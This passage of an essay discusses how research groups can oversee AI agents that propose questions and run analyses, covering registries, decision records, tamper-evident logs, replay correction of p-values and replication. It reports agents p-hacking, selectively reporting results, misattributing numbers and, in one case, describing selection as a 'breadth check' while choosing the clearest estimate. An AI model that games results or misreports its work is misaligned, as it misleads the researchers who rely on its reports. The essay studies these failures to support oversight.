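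If *p* is the person's favourite position and *q* is the status quo below it, the person will accept anything up to 2*p* − *q*, which is 12 here. An agent that favoured 15 could therefore get 12, or slightly less. If the laboratory had already been at 4, the limit would have been 8. The proposer gains power as the fallback gets worse, so a group with a decent project of its own ready can bargain much harder than one whose only alternative is to leave expensive computers idle.

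The outcome changes once the person can add an option:

| What the person can do | Options | Choice | Distance from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or refuse one proposal | 0, 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Pick from the agent's list | 0, 9, 10, 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Add a rough option to the agent's proposal | 0, 7, 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Write the question | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The added option doesn't need to be good. Anything between 2 and 10 is closer to 6 than the agent's proposal is, so a person's hasty paragraph about a vague idea can be better than the agent's polished plan. A longer list from the agent helps much less if every option on it is near 10.

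The model also explains why a group may find it hard to go back. Once the laboratory moves to 10, 10 becomes the status quo. The person would now accept 6, or anything else above 2, but an agent whose proposals favour 10 won't propose any of these. The laboratory stays at 10 until a person proposes something else.

This result depends on the strong assumptions that directions differ in only one respect and that the person cares only how far a direction is from 6, not which side it is on. It also assumes that the person understands the proposal, that the agent makes one offer and knows what the person will accept, and that a refusal leaves everything as it was. Real laboratories can send a proposal back and ask for another, which weakens the proposer if someone has the time and knows what to ask for. A person's move from 6 to 8 also isn't capture if the agent made a good case and the person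 learned from it.

A steady habit of proposing satellite projects would give the same 10, so the example works even if the agent doesn't want anything. Strategy changes the result only when the agent's habitual proposal exceeds the person's limit. An agent that favoured 15 would propose 15 and be refused, while a strategic one would propose 12. Developers could unintentionally teach an agent roughly where that limit lies by training it on which of its proposals people approved.

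### Registered Reports

In a Registered Report, people outside the research group judge the question before anyone has results. The researchers send a journal their question, hypotheses, method and planned analysis. Reviewers can ask for changes, and once they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The reviewers then check the finished paper against that plan. Some journals publish the protocol first and the results as a second paper, according to Gundersen, a computer scientist who described the format in a column for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

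The best-known evidence comes from psychology. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

Some of that gap has nothing to do with the format. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, often of findings that people already doubted. Among the original studies, half supported the hypothesis. Researchers may also choose the format when they expect a null result or think the hypothesis is unlikely. Still, it is hard to believe that psychologists working in the usual way are right 96% of the time, and these confounds seem too small to explain the whole gap.

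A field could lower its rate of positive results by testing silly ideas, so a low rate isn't enough to show that its research is good. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues looked at quality more directly in *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports compared with the standard publishing model* (2021). They asked 353 researchers to rate Registered Reports and comparable ordinary papers. The Registered Reports scored clearly higher on the rigour of their methods and analysis, and about the same on novelty and creativity. The scientists who wrote them had again chosen the format themselves, but the result is still evidence against the fear that early review produces dull questions.

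AI researchers have rarely used Registered Reports. When Gundersen checked the 20 top-ranked AI journals, none offered the format, though more than 250 journals across the sciences did at the time. The field publishes mainly through annual conferences with one deadline and one round of review, which leaves no time to run the experiment between review of the plan and review of the results. Researchers also race to publish new ideas first, and much of their work is exploratory, with no hypothesis to register yet. An earlier survey had found that 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental, so Gundersen rejected the excuse that AI research is mostly theoretical. Agents make the timing worse because they can finish an analysis in minutes, while reviewers take weeks or months.

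Registered Reports protect well against false results. They also let someone outside the group call a question pointless before anyone has spent money on it. But reviewers see one study at a time, so they would not have noticed the street-tree laboratory's drift.

### A registry that agents write to

In a May 2026 position paper, Bisht and colleagues propose a form of preregistration fast enough for AI agents. Before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test, an AI system would have to enter its hypothesis in a central, public repository in a structured, machine-readable format. People have resisted preregistration outside medicine partly because it is extra work. An agent would register through one more automatic call in its pipeline, so anyone who skipped this step would have done so deliberately. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that getting the world to agree on one repository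 and comply would be difficult.

They propose the registry to counter selective reporting, and it looks useful for that, since a program could count the variants that a laboratory registered but never published.

The registry does much less to safeguard the choice of research direction. If an agent writes the entry, the time stamp shows only that the agent settled on a hypothesis before testing it. Bisht and colleagues discuss the search for better solid materials to carry charge inside batteries. An AI system can generate candidate materials to suit a specified property, but somebody must first judge whether the field is held up by poor conductivity, by instability where the materials meet, or by the difficulty of manufacturing at scale. An entry predicting that a certain compound will conduct well assumes that poor conductivity is the obstacle, and registering more such entries would not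 test that assumption.

Bisht and colleagues want AI systems that can eventually identify worthwhile questions without instruction, and they suggest using the registry to train them, not to keep that judgement with people. Models would learn from the failed hypotheses that journals leave out. Because Bisht and colleagues found that models from different developers produce similar hypotheses, they also suggest using the spread of entries in the registry to reward models for proposing something different. This might well broaden the lists that people pick from. It could also pull agents away from a direction that people had chosen on purpose, because a crowded topic would earn less reward even if a funder had good reasons to concentrate work on it.

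The registry would be more useful here if it required each entry to cite a research direction that a named person had written and signed earlier. People would write only a few directions a year, however many hypotheses there were. However, the agent would decide which direction its hypothesis belonged to, and a direction like "understand why street trees die" covers almost anything. Even so, a group could count its entries under each direction every month, which would have exposed the street-tree laboratory's drift early.

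### Recording which choices AI shaped

A registry entry records the research question but not how people chose it. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 3 December), Trattner (2026) points out that journals ask authors whether they used AI, but not which of their decisions it influenced. Because AI systems now help researchers decide what to study, Trattner proposes that researchers keep a short record during the work so that others can check those choices. *Disclosure is not documentation* makes a similar argument and recommends recording more detail, including the task, the tool, the kind of prompt, what happened to the output and how a person verified it.

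The street-tree laboratory might write in such an entry that an agent proposed twelve projects in March, that the group accepted eight and rejected a root study because the sensors were unreliable, and that no member had proposed a project of their own. The entry would take five minutes to write, and a funder would learn more from it about who was setting the research agenda than from a statement such as "the authors used AI tools in preparing this work".

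Keeping the record during the work matters because, after six months on a project, a researcher may sincerely remember an agent's suggestion as their own idea. The record doesn't stop a group from letting agents choose everything and accurately writing that down, but it makes the capture visible, so that others can object.

*TRACE* (2026) describes software that keeps such a record automatically. Each change to a project's files links to a log of the researcher's exact instructions and the agent's actions, choices and tests. The software records that a person accepted a piece of work only when someone issues a command that names them. Until then, the work stays marked "not reviewed", or "reviewed by a model" if only another AI system has looked at it. Work can also be marked "accepted by a delegated actor" if a researcher has authorised someone or something else to accept it. A group could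 use that label for nearly all its work, but anyone could see that it had done so.

### What scientists want to keep

The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (November 2026). The scientists were keen to hand over time-consuming tasks such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and doing paperwork. They hoped that automating these could free them to do more fieldwork, mentor more and come up with more new ideas themselves.

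The scientists also wanted a say in which research tasks agents take on, how agents do them and how the results are evaluated. They wanted to see how an agent reached an answer, including which sources it left out, to know who is responsible for a finding, and to limit which files an agent can open. One early-career biologist was deliberately using AI less while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another scientist doubted that a correct result was enough if the researcher learned nothing from producing it. The same worry applies to the skill of judging research questions.

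EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that the interviews found no single boundary for acceptable use, as the scientists set different limits for different tasks. The 17 interviewees came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so they can't be assumed to represent scientists in general. People also don't always keep the decisions they say they want to keep. The scientists in Liao and colleagues' much larger sample often chose to ask a model for research directions.

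### Whether models could screen the proposals

A group that wants to keep choosing its own research questions but can't read every proposal might ask a model to throw out the bad ones first, and the temptation to do so is growing. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses as AI made other stages of research easier.

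*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the AI safety research proposals that researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other and felt strongly confident. The model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

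The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Nearly all the other models, including several that lead on general tests of agents, were statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, since Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

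There is some reason to doubt the human figure, which measures agreement with another researcher because nobody ran the proposed studies to find out which were worth doing. It also applies only to clear cases. Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another just 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. Some disagreements came from carelessness, and in 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently. A more capable model couldn't settle that last kind of disagreement. It could only side with one of the researchers, and a group that used it as a filter would adopt that person's priorities without having discussed them.

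A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the online forum LessWrong objected that neither side had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection about effort has some support, since Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest. But ten minutes is probably more than a busy laboratory head would spend. At that pace, the 44 proposals on the street-tree laboratory's list for the fourth month would take more than seven hours.

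*InsightPro* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. Three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas from 12 domains without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. Soundness was the only criterion on which the model agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. The ideas came from six different systems, so they may have varied more in quality than the *TASTE* proposals, which all came from one system that had already discarded its weaker attempts. A group drawing up a shortlist mostly has to choose between decent proposals, and models may fail at this even if they can tell good work from poor work across a wide range.

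Models do better once somebody has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Sherburn then measured how much computing power each model needed to match the best human expert on each of eight tasks. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the expert, though the margin is uncertain with so few tasks. People who let models design their experiments may therefore lose little quality. Sherburn did not test how well models choose a problem, so the results do not support letting them choose the research question.

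Screening by expected success could also discard worthwhile ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with papers that people went on to write, and found that reviewers gave the lowest chance of success to proposals with no human counterpart. It attributes this to the models' poor taste, which may be right, particularly as its published examples come from small models. But reviewers also gave one real 2026 paper a soundness score of zero and guessed that an AI had written it, so a filter that copied their judgement would have rejected that paper.

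Using models to check whether a proposal fits a research direction that a person wrote looks more promising. The models in *TASTE* failed partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions asked judges not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs. This bias might help when screening for fit, and a person would still judge which of the remaining proposals were any good. Nobody has yet shown that models can do this screening reliably, and *TASTE* wasn't designed to test it.

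### Approval without reading

Any safeguard that depends on a signature assumes that the person read what they signed. No published study seems to have measured how often researchers approve an agent's research question without reading it. The nearest figure comes from Liao and colleagues, who found that scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests. The scientists may have read the rest of the output and found it good enough. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when a request called for more expertise, which suggests that they were rationing their attention sensibly.

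Bisht and colleagues consider the objection that human oversight may become nominal as AI systems improve, so that "co-scientist" becomes a label for a system that works alone. They reply that people will step back only from the parts of research where developers have solved the underlying problems. This seems too optimistic. People also step back because they have forty proposals to read and little time, even if no one has solved the problem of choosing good questions.

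The danger depends on how a person chooses the question. Someone who approves single proposals unread has given the agent the whole decision, and someone who skims a list and takes the top item has given away nearly as much. Writing the question protects against this better because the person has to think of the words, though they can still paste in an agent's.

A laboratory could measure its own rate with fairly little effort. It could log how long each proposal stayed open before someone approved it, and occasionally plant a proposal that plainly falls outside every direction the group has chosen. In the street-tree laboratory, that might be a well-written plan to study seaweed. If members approved three of the ten planted proposals in a year, the head would have good reason to doubt the group's other approvals.

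## Disclosing every run

An agent's finished report may describe only one of a hundred analyses, so even a person who wrote a good question and read the proposal carefully can be misled about what the agent did. A group that discloses every run also publishes the other ninety-nine, each with its code, settings, outcome and reason for stopping. The settings include the version of the data, any random seed, the model behind the agent and the prompt it received.

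The reason for stopping a run is easy to leave out. Without it, a reader of the street-tree laboratory's log might assume that the agents had looked at the soil and found nothing, when the readings were too noisy to tell.

### Why the denominator matters

Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong no more than 5% of the time. A test of an effect that doesn't exist therefore has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. The chance that *k* such independent tests produce at least one false hit is 1 − 0.95^*k*.

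| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false hit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

A paper that reports the only test its authors ran can be word for word identical to one that reports the best of 100. Readers can't judge how much the result is worth without knowing the number of tests, the denominator. Analyses of one dataset usually overlap, so the risk of a false positive rises more slowly than in the table, but an agent can easily run enough extra analyses to offset the difference.

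Publishing the code and data behind the reported result doesn't supply this number. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, notes that such files don't by themselves expose unreported tuning. Some organisations have started reviewing agent sessions instead. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company whose staff use an agent to compare versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent suggested p-hacking techniques, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The company now audits completed sessions for exclusions added afterwards and for searches across measures or time windows.

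### Selection inside AI scientist systems

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, September 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine learning project from idea to paper. Both try several candidate experiments and score them automatically to decide which to take further. Machine learning researchers normally keep back a test set, data reserved for one final check. If they use test scores to choose among candidates, the winner will look better than it is.

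Luo and colleagues invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. From each project's logs they took five candidates that ranked clearly from best to worst on every dataset. They then inverted only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A scoring step that ignored the test set would have made the same choices as before.

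| Share of 200 trials | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best candidate, true test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Chose the same candidate, inverted test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Chose the worst candidate, true test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Chose the same candidate, inverted test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems selected on the test set, The AI Scientist v2 heavily. This was more a design fault than a sign of dishonesty, since the developers had let the scoring step see the test scores and could fix the fault by hiding them. But a reader of the papers could not have known about the selection. Both systems also sometimes ran experiments on a subset of the data or on data they had made up, and some of the papers didn't disclose this.

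Luo and colleagues then measured how much the logs would help an auditor. They assembled 200 projects, half of them faulty, for each of four faults: badly chosen benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misuse of measures, and selection after the fact. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified 51% of the projects correctly from the paper alone, about chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. For selection after the fact, the logs and code raised the share of faulty projects it caught from 32% to 67%, while its false alarm rate barely changed, from 25% to 27%.

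The researchers inserted the test-data leaks and misused measures by hand, and edited the logs to match, because the systems rarely or never produced these faults on their own. The auditor raised false alarms on 30% of sound projects overall. If one project in ten had a fault, an auditor checking 100 projects would flag about eight of the ten faulty ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones. More than three quarters of its warnings would be false, and a person would have to separate them from the real ones.

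### Newer systems

Stronger agents still misreport their work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 open research problems each, and an AI judge checked whether each paper matched the work behind it. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed. Six agents had no passing papers, while the best had 11.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether the number was somewhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95% of these. A useful log therefore has to link each reported number to the run that produced it.

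The pass rate is uncertain because a second AI judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe a case closer to p-hacking, from a 2026 case study called InnovationEval. Agents did many near-identical training runs, submitted the best one for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all, though their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Little of the improvement remained once the evaluator corrected for this selection.

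Agents don't always select favourable results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined the raw model calls and all the code behind two agent-written papers. Seven of 11 survey respondents had expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick, but the agents instead gave up their initial marketable claims in favour of negative results. Two papers are too few to establish a rate, but they show that logs can provide evidence against selective reporting as well as evidence of it.

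A group that checks the logs of only its most impressive results, after choosing them, is checking too late. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents and found that rule-breaking runs were over-represented among the highest scores. It recommends auditing the runs before ranking them.

### Making a log complete and hard to alter

The simplest method is to tell the agent to keep a log. Autoresearch, an open-source project in which agents improve the training of a small language model, requires them to record every experiment in a single file, including failures, according to *BAITBENCH* (2026). This takes almost no effort, but an agent that fails to record an experiment leaves no trace of the omission.

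Automatic capture by the computing platform removes that dependence. Keita and Homan (2026) argue in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that software should write the log entry before an agent's action can take effect, so that everything the agent does through its tools is recorded. They built a tool, K-Veritas, that also covers ordinary experiments. A researcher adds a short prefix to the usual command, and the tool records the code, the printed output and the hardware activity. An independent service then signs a fingerprint of the record with a key the researcher never holds. The tool also counts failed and interrupted runs, so the signed report gives both the total number of runs and the number kept.

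Keita and Homan acknowledge that the tool can't record runs on machines where it isn't installed, and that somebody who controls the operating system can feed it false readings. A group can close the first gap for its agents by giving them accounts on only one monitored system, but a person could still do an unrecorded run on a laptop.

A complete log is little use if somebody can edit it later. The usual defence is a hash chain, an idea that *NovaFabric* (2026) traces to Haber and Stornetta's work on digital time stamps. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody deletes entry 57, which records a failed soil pilot, entry 58 still contains the hash of entry 57, so anyone who checks the chain will find the gap.

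The person who runs the log could still recalculate every fingerprint from entry 58 onwards. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders must still trust an organisation that keeps the log inside its own systems. The remedy is to send the latest fingerprint at regular intervals to somewhere outside the organisation, such as a time-stamping service or a public blockchain. The recorder in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) added about 48 millionths of a second per event, and publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events cost $2.30. It detected every edit, deletion and reordering in the tests. But Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly don't promise a complete record. The log still omits any run that never reached the recorder, and secure storage doesn't correct false entries.

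Comparing the log with the compute bill can reveal some of those missing runs, because a cloud provider charges for an experiment whether or not it worked. If the provider bills a group for 1,000 processor hours and the log accounts for 900, the group has to explain the other 100. This works well for training large models, where one hidden run can cost thousands of dollars, but badly for statistics. In one set of experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, an agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to execute it, so a hidden regression would be too small to notice on the bill. Work on a member's own computer doesn't appear on the bill at all.

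### Two human precedents

A 2007 United States law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. Monique Anderson and colleagues, in *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (2015), examined 13,327 trials that probably fell under the law. Sponsors had reported results on time for 13.4% of them, and at any point in the study period for 38.3%.

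The government clarified the rules in 2017, and compliance improved. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre, in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), found that sponsors had reported 40.9% of 4,209 trials on time and 63.8% at all. Regulators could fine a late sponsor more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone.

More than a third of the results were therefore missing despite the law. Part of the excuse is that writing up results takes work, but that wouldn't apply to agents whose platform records everything. DeVito and colleagues could count the missing trials because sponsors had to register a trial separately from reporting its results. An agent's log should likewise open an entry when a run starts, so that a run without an outcome is visible as a gap.

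The second precedent comes from AI companies. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, and developers advertise their positions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. A developer could test many variants and publish only the score it liked. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above their true level.

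The operators disputed parts of the analysis and argued that a developer who tests more models isn't treating anyone unfairly. That may be so, but a visitor who sees only one score can't adjust for the other 26. The platform already had a complete record, since all the votes passed through it, but the record was private, so outsiders had to estimate the number of variants.

### Correcting a result by replaying the agent

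In *Inference After Coding Agents* (November 2026), Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich offer a way to measure selection without relying on anyone's account of it. To show how bad the problem can be, they first simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary employment programme that had 2,000 participants and no effect on anything. They then asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

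The data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. By the formula above, 18 independent tests, one for each measurement, would give at least one false hit about 60% of the time. Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna must have searched well beyond the list of outcomes, for example by trying different subgroups and ways of adjusting the data.

The correction uses two things that a human analyst can't offer. A researcher can reset an agent so that it remembers nothing, and the agent leaves behind code that anyone can run on other data. The procedure has four steps:

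1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis with a p-value, the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as strong. Call it *p*.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples, for example 200 of the 2,000 participants at a time, and run the agent's finished code on each. They sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the code gives a p-value of *p* or less, and the rest.
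3. They reset the agent and give it subsamples from both groups, each time with the original prompt, and record how often it picks the same analysis again.
4. They compare the two rates.

The agent picks the analysis again at rate *a* on favourable subsamples and at rate *b* on the others. If there is no real effect, a share *p* of all datasets will be favourable, so the overall rate is *s* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*. The selection multiplier is λ = *a* / *s*, and the corrected p-value is λ × *p*. The multiplier is 1, which leaves the p-value unchanged, if the agent picks the analysis equally often whatever the result, and large if the agent picks it mostly when the result looks good.

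Gunsilius and colleagues worked through an example using data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding on how a higher minimum wage had affected employment. It found a rise in employment with a p-value of 0.0252. It picked the same analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others. This gives an overall rate of about 7.3% and a multiplier of 1.72, which raises the p-value to a corrected 0.043. That is still under 0.05, but the upper confidence limit was 0.052, so the finding was no longer significant under the researchers' cautious test.

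The correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1% on the simulated employment data. On real data from three economics experiments, where the researchers had scrambled or invented the treatment so that it could have no effect, false positives fell from 97.1% to 5.9%.

The correction also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test specified in advance detected the effect in 78.8% of datasets, while the corrected test detected it in 49.5%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99.0% and 87.9%. A group that knows what it wants to test should therefore preregister the analysis and use replay for exploratory work, where nobody could have written the plan in advance.

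### What the correction assumes

The prompt must not depend on the data. If a person looks at early results and tells the agent to try women under 30, replaying the agent won't reproduce that person's choice. The sampled units must also be independent of one another. The street-tree laboratory would have trouble meeting this condition because neighbouring trees share soil and weather. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude spatial data of this kind.

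The method works only if the agent picks the reported analysis reasonably often across replays. In 19 of 99 simulated datasets, no replay picked it, so the method gave no estimate. The agent's tendency to select must also be similar on small and large samples, but an effect it notices among 2,000 people may be invisible among 200. Gunsilius and colleagues call this requirement a substantive restriction, and running more replays doesn't help if it isn't met.

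One of the method's assumptions, "Trust your agent", is that the code does what the agent says it does, and that the agent describes its analysis accurately and recognises when a replay has chosen the same one. The method doesn't require the agent to admit to searching. For the minimum-wage study, the researchers had a stronger model check the matches.

Replay takes machine time instead of reading time, which suits a group short of human hours, but it isn't cheap. The largest version of the simulation used 640 replays for each analysis, which would cost over $1,000 at the $1.68 per analysis in Miao and colleagues' study. Someone must also keep the exact model and prompt, and developers withdraw models. Luo and colleagues had to replace one of the models in The AI Scientist v2 for this reason. If a disclosure arrives after the model is gone, people can still read it but can't replay the analysis.

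### Agents that select while denying it

Agents' own statements are a poor guide to whether they selected their results. In another test, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna international survey data on immigration and support for welfare, with a request from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank. After its first regression, the agent described the remaining regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then estimated the same model for six outcomes and chose the one with the clearest negative estimate. On replay, its multiplier was 2.42, which raised the p-value from 0.0123 to 0.0299.

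The agent ignored the think tank's politics, since it chose a result that a pro-immigration group would not welcome. This fits a change that Gunsilius and colleagues found when they repeated Miao and colleagues' experiment, in which agents with opposing beliefs about immigration reached opposing results. The effect appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Newer agents may be harder to steer with a stated belief but still select whatever results look significant.

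One good case is weak evidence that a model will report results reliably. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to lead with the most compelling result because it had looked at about 30 results. Its multiplier there was almost exactly 1. But it reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated datasets with no effects.

Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run. GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses of the minimum-wage data and applied a standard adjustment, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Replay raised it only to 0.053. The agent's count was unstable, ranging from 6 to 194 when it ran on subsamples. Disclosure is also limited because even a complete list of runs leaves out the analyses the agent would have tried if its first results had looked different. Readers still need the list to see what the agent did, but dividing the significance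 threshold by the number of runs doesn't reliably give the right correction.

The corrections also tended to appear where a busy reader would miss them. Depending on the agent, 7% to 25% of the significant reports on simulated data gave the corrected p-value in the opening, and 31% to 85% had openings that gave no concrete reason to doubt the finding. An agent can disclose everything in the body of a report and still mislead someone who reads only the first paragraph.

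### Who summarises the log

Disclosure does more for the choice of direction than an analysis plan does, because it shows what the agents gave up. In the street-tree laboratory, a count from the log after three months would look like this:

| Direction | Started | Stopped because of noisy data | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil and roots | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Leaf canopy | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Anyone who saw this table could ask whether the group should buy better sensors. The finished reports would not prompt that question, because none of them covered a project that had stopped. Trattner's decision record would show how the group chose its projects, and the log shows what happened to them.

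A log can also reveal choices that nobody would think to report in a paper. When Luo and colleagues asked Agent Laboratory to choose four of 20 benchmarks, it took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, although the researchers shuffled the order each time. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest group 18% of the time, which rose to 47% when it could see the best previous score on each benchmark.

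Mistakes in reading results can steer later work as well. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) scored the records of 119 agent runs. In one set of runs, agents trying to train a small language model faster built on 91% of the results they read as improvements, though only 16% of those results beat the best so far. They built on just 20% of the results they read as failures. The agents' reading mattered much less on a chip-design task, where they built on 52% of supposed improvements and 60% of supposed failures.

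Disclosing every run helps only if someone reads the logs, and few people can read them as fast as agents produce them. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes how independent evaluators spent hours tracing one AI scientist system's code and logs to work out what it had actually optimised. This took nearly as much effort as doing the original research, so a group with a hundred such logs a month will ask an agent to summarise them.

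That agent then chooses what people see. It might write that noisy sensors continue to limit the soil work while the canopy work is productive, or that seven soil projects stopped because they needed better sensors and no soil project finished last month. Both summaries are accurate, but the first supports more canopy studies and the second supports new equipment. Even if the agent can't change any entry in a hash-chained log, it can shape the next budget by choosing which entries to mention.

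Auditing agents can help with narrower jobs, such as checking whether a claim matches its evidence. They do this better when the records are well organised. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), they were more accurate on the records of the paper's own system than on those of two others, one of which kept everything in an unstructured folder. Fixed programs can be safer for simple questions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a language model confirmed more of the sound numbers than their rule-based checker did, but also accepted about three times as many numbers from the wrong source.

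To track where its research is heading, a group can count runs much as it could count entries in a registry. People choose the columns in advance, such as runs started, stopped and reported, and a short script produces the same table every month, so the agents don't control its layout or order. The agents may still choose the label for why a run stopped, and "noisy data" could cover a broken sensor, a bad analysis or an agent that gave up early. Somebody has to open a few entries to find out, and can pick them at random.

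Even a complete, tamper-proof log omits questions that no one proposed, so the group still has to compare the log with a list of research directions written by someone other than the agents.

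## Replication by differently trained models

Even a complete log can't show whether an agent's conclusion is right, and a model that misses a certain kind of mistake will probably miss it again when it reads its own log. Replication by a differently trained model means having a system from another developer test the claim, in the hope that the two models have different weaknesses.

### What the second model receives

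Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data. It can show that a number in a paper doesn't come from the files, but it repeats every bad choice in the code. Replication tests the same claim with new data, new code or both. When a second developer's model reran the analyses in Fujimura's experiment, it was reproducing them.

Suppose the street-tree laboratory's agents report that young trees in dense soil die more often. The group could ask a second model for any of these checks:

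| Check | What the second model receives | What it must rebuild | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Data, code and reported numbers | Nothing | A number that the code doesn't produce |
| Replication with new code | The question, the raw data, the definition of death and the decision rule | Cleaning, exclusions, regression and code | A bug, or a choice that the result depends on |
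| Replication with new data | The question, the definition of death and the decision rule | All of the above, using trees in another city | A pattern peculiar to the first set of trees |

For either kind of replication, the group withholds the first agent's code, estimates and conclusion. It also withholds the cleaned data, because they already contain the agent's decisions about which sensors to drop. If the group gave the replicating model its whole preregistered plan, including the exclusions and the regression, it would learn only whether the first agent had carried out the plan correctly.

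Tests of replicating agents differ in how much they give the agent. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, describe some that ask the agent to score a finished reproduction, some that supply the original code to run, as Alizadeh and colleagues do, and some that delete parts of the code for the agent to fill in. Giving the agent more makes its work easier to grade, but the result then shows less about whether the original claim holds up.

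A script can apply the decision rule to both sets of estimates and report whether the conclusions match. If they don't, an agent can look for the cause by swapping choices one at a time until the result changes, for example by putting the second model's exclusions into the first model's code. A person who knows the subject should then judge which choice was better. A third model could also assess the choices, but if it came from the same family as one of the other two, it might be biased towards that model's choices. Bertran and colleagues found that agents reach very different conclusions from the same data and hypothesis, so a failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong.

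### What independence is worth

Replication by a differently trained model gives people a reason to look for an error only when the two models disagree, so its value depends on how often both make the same mistake.

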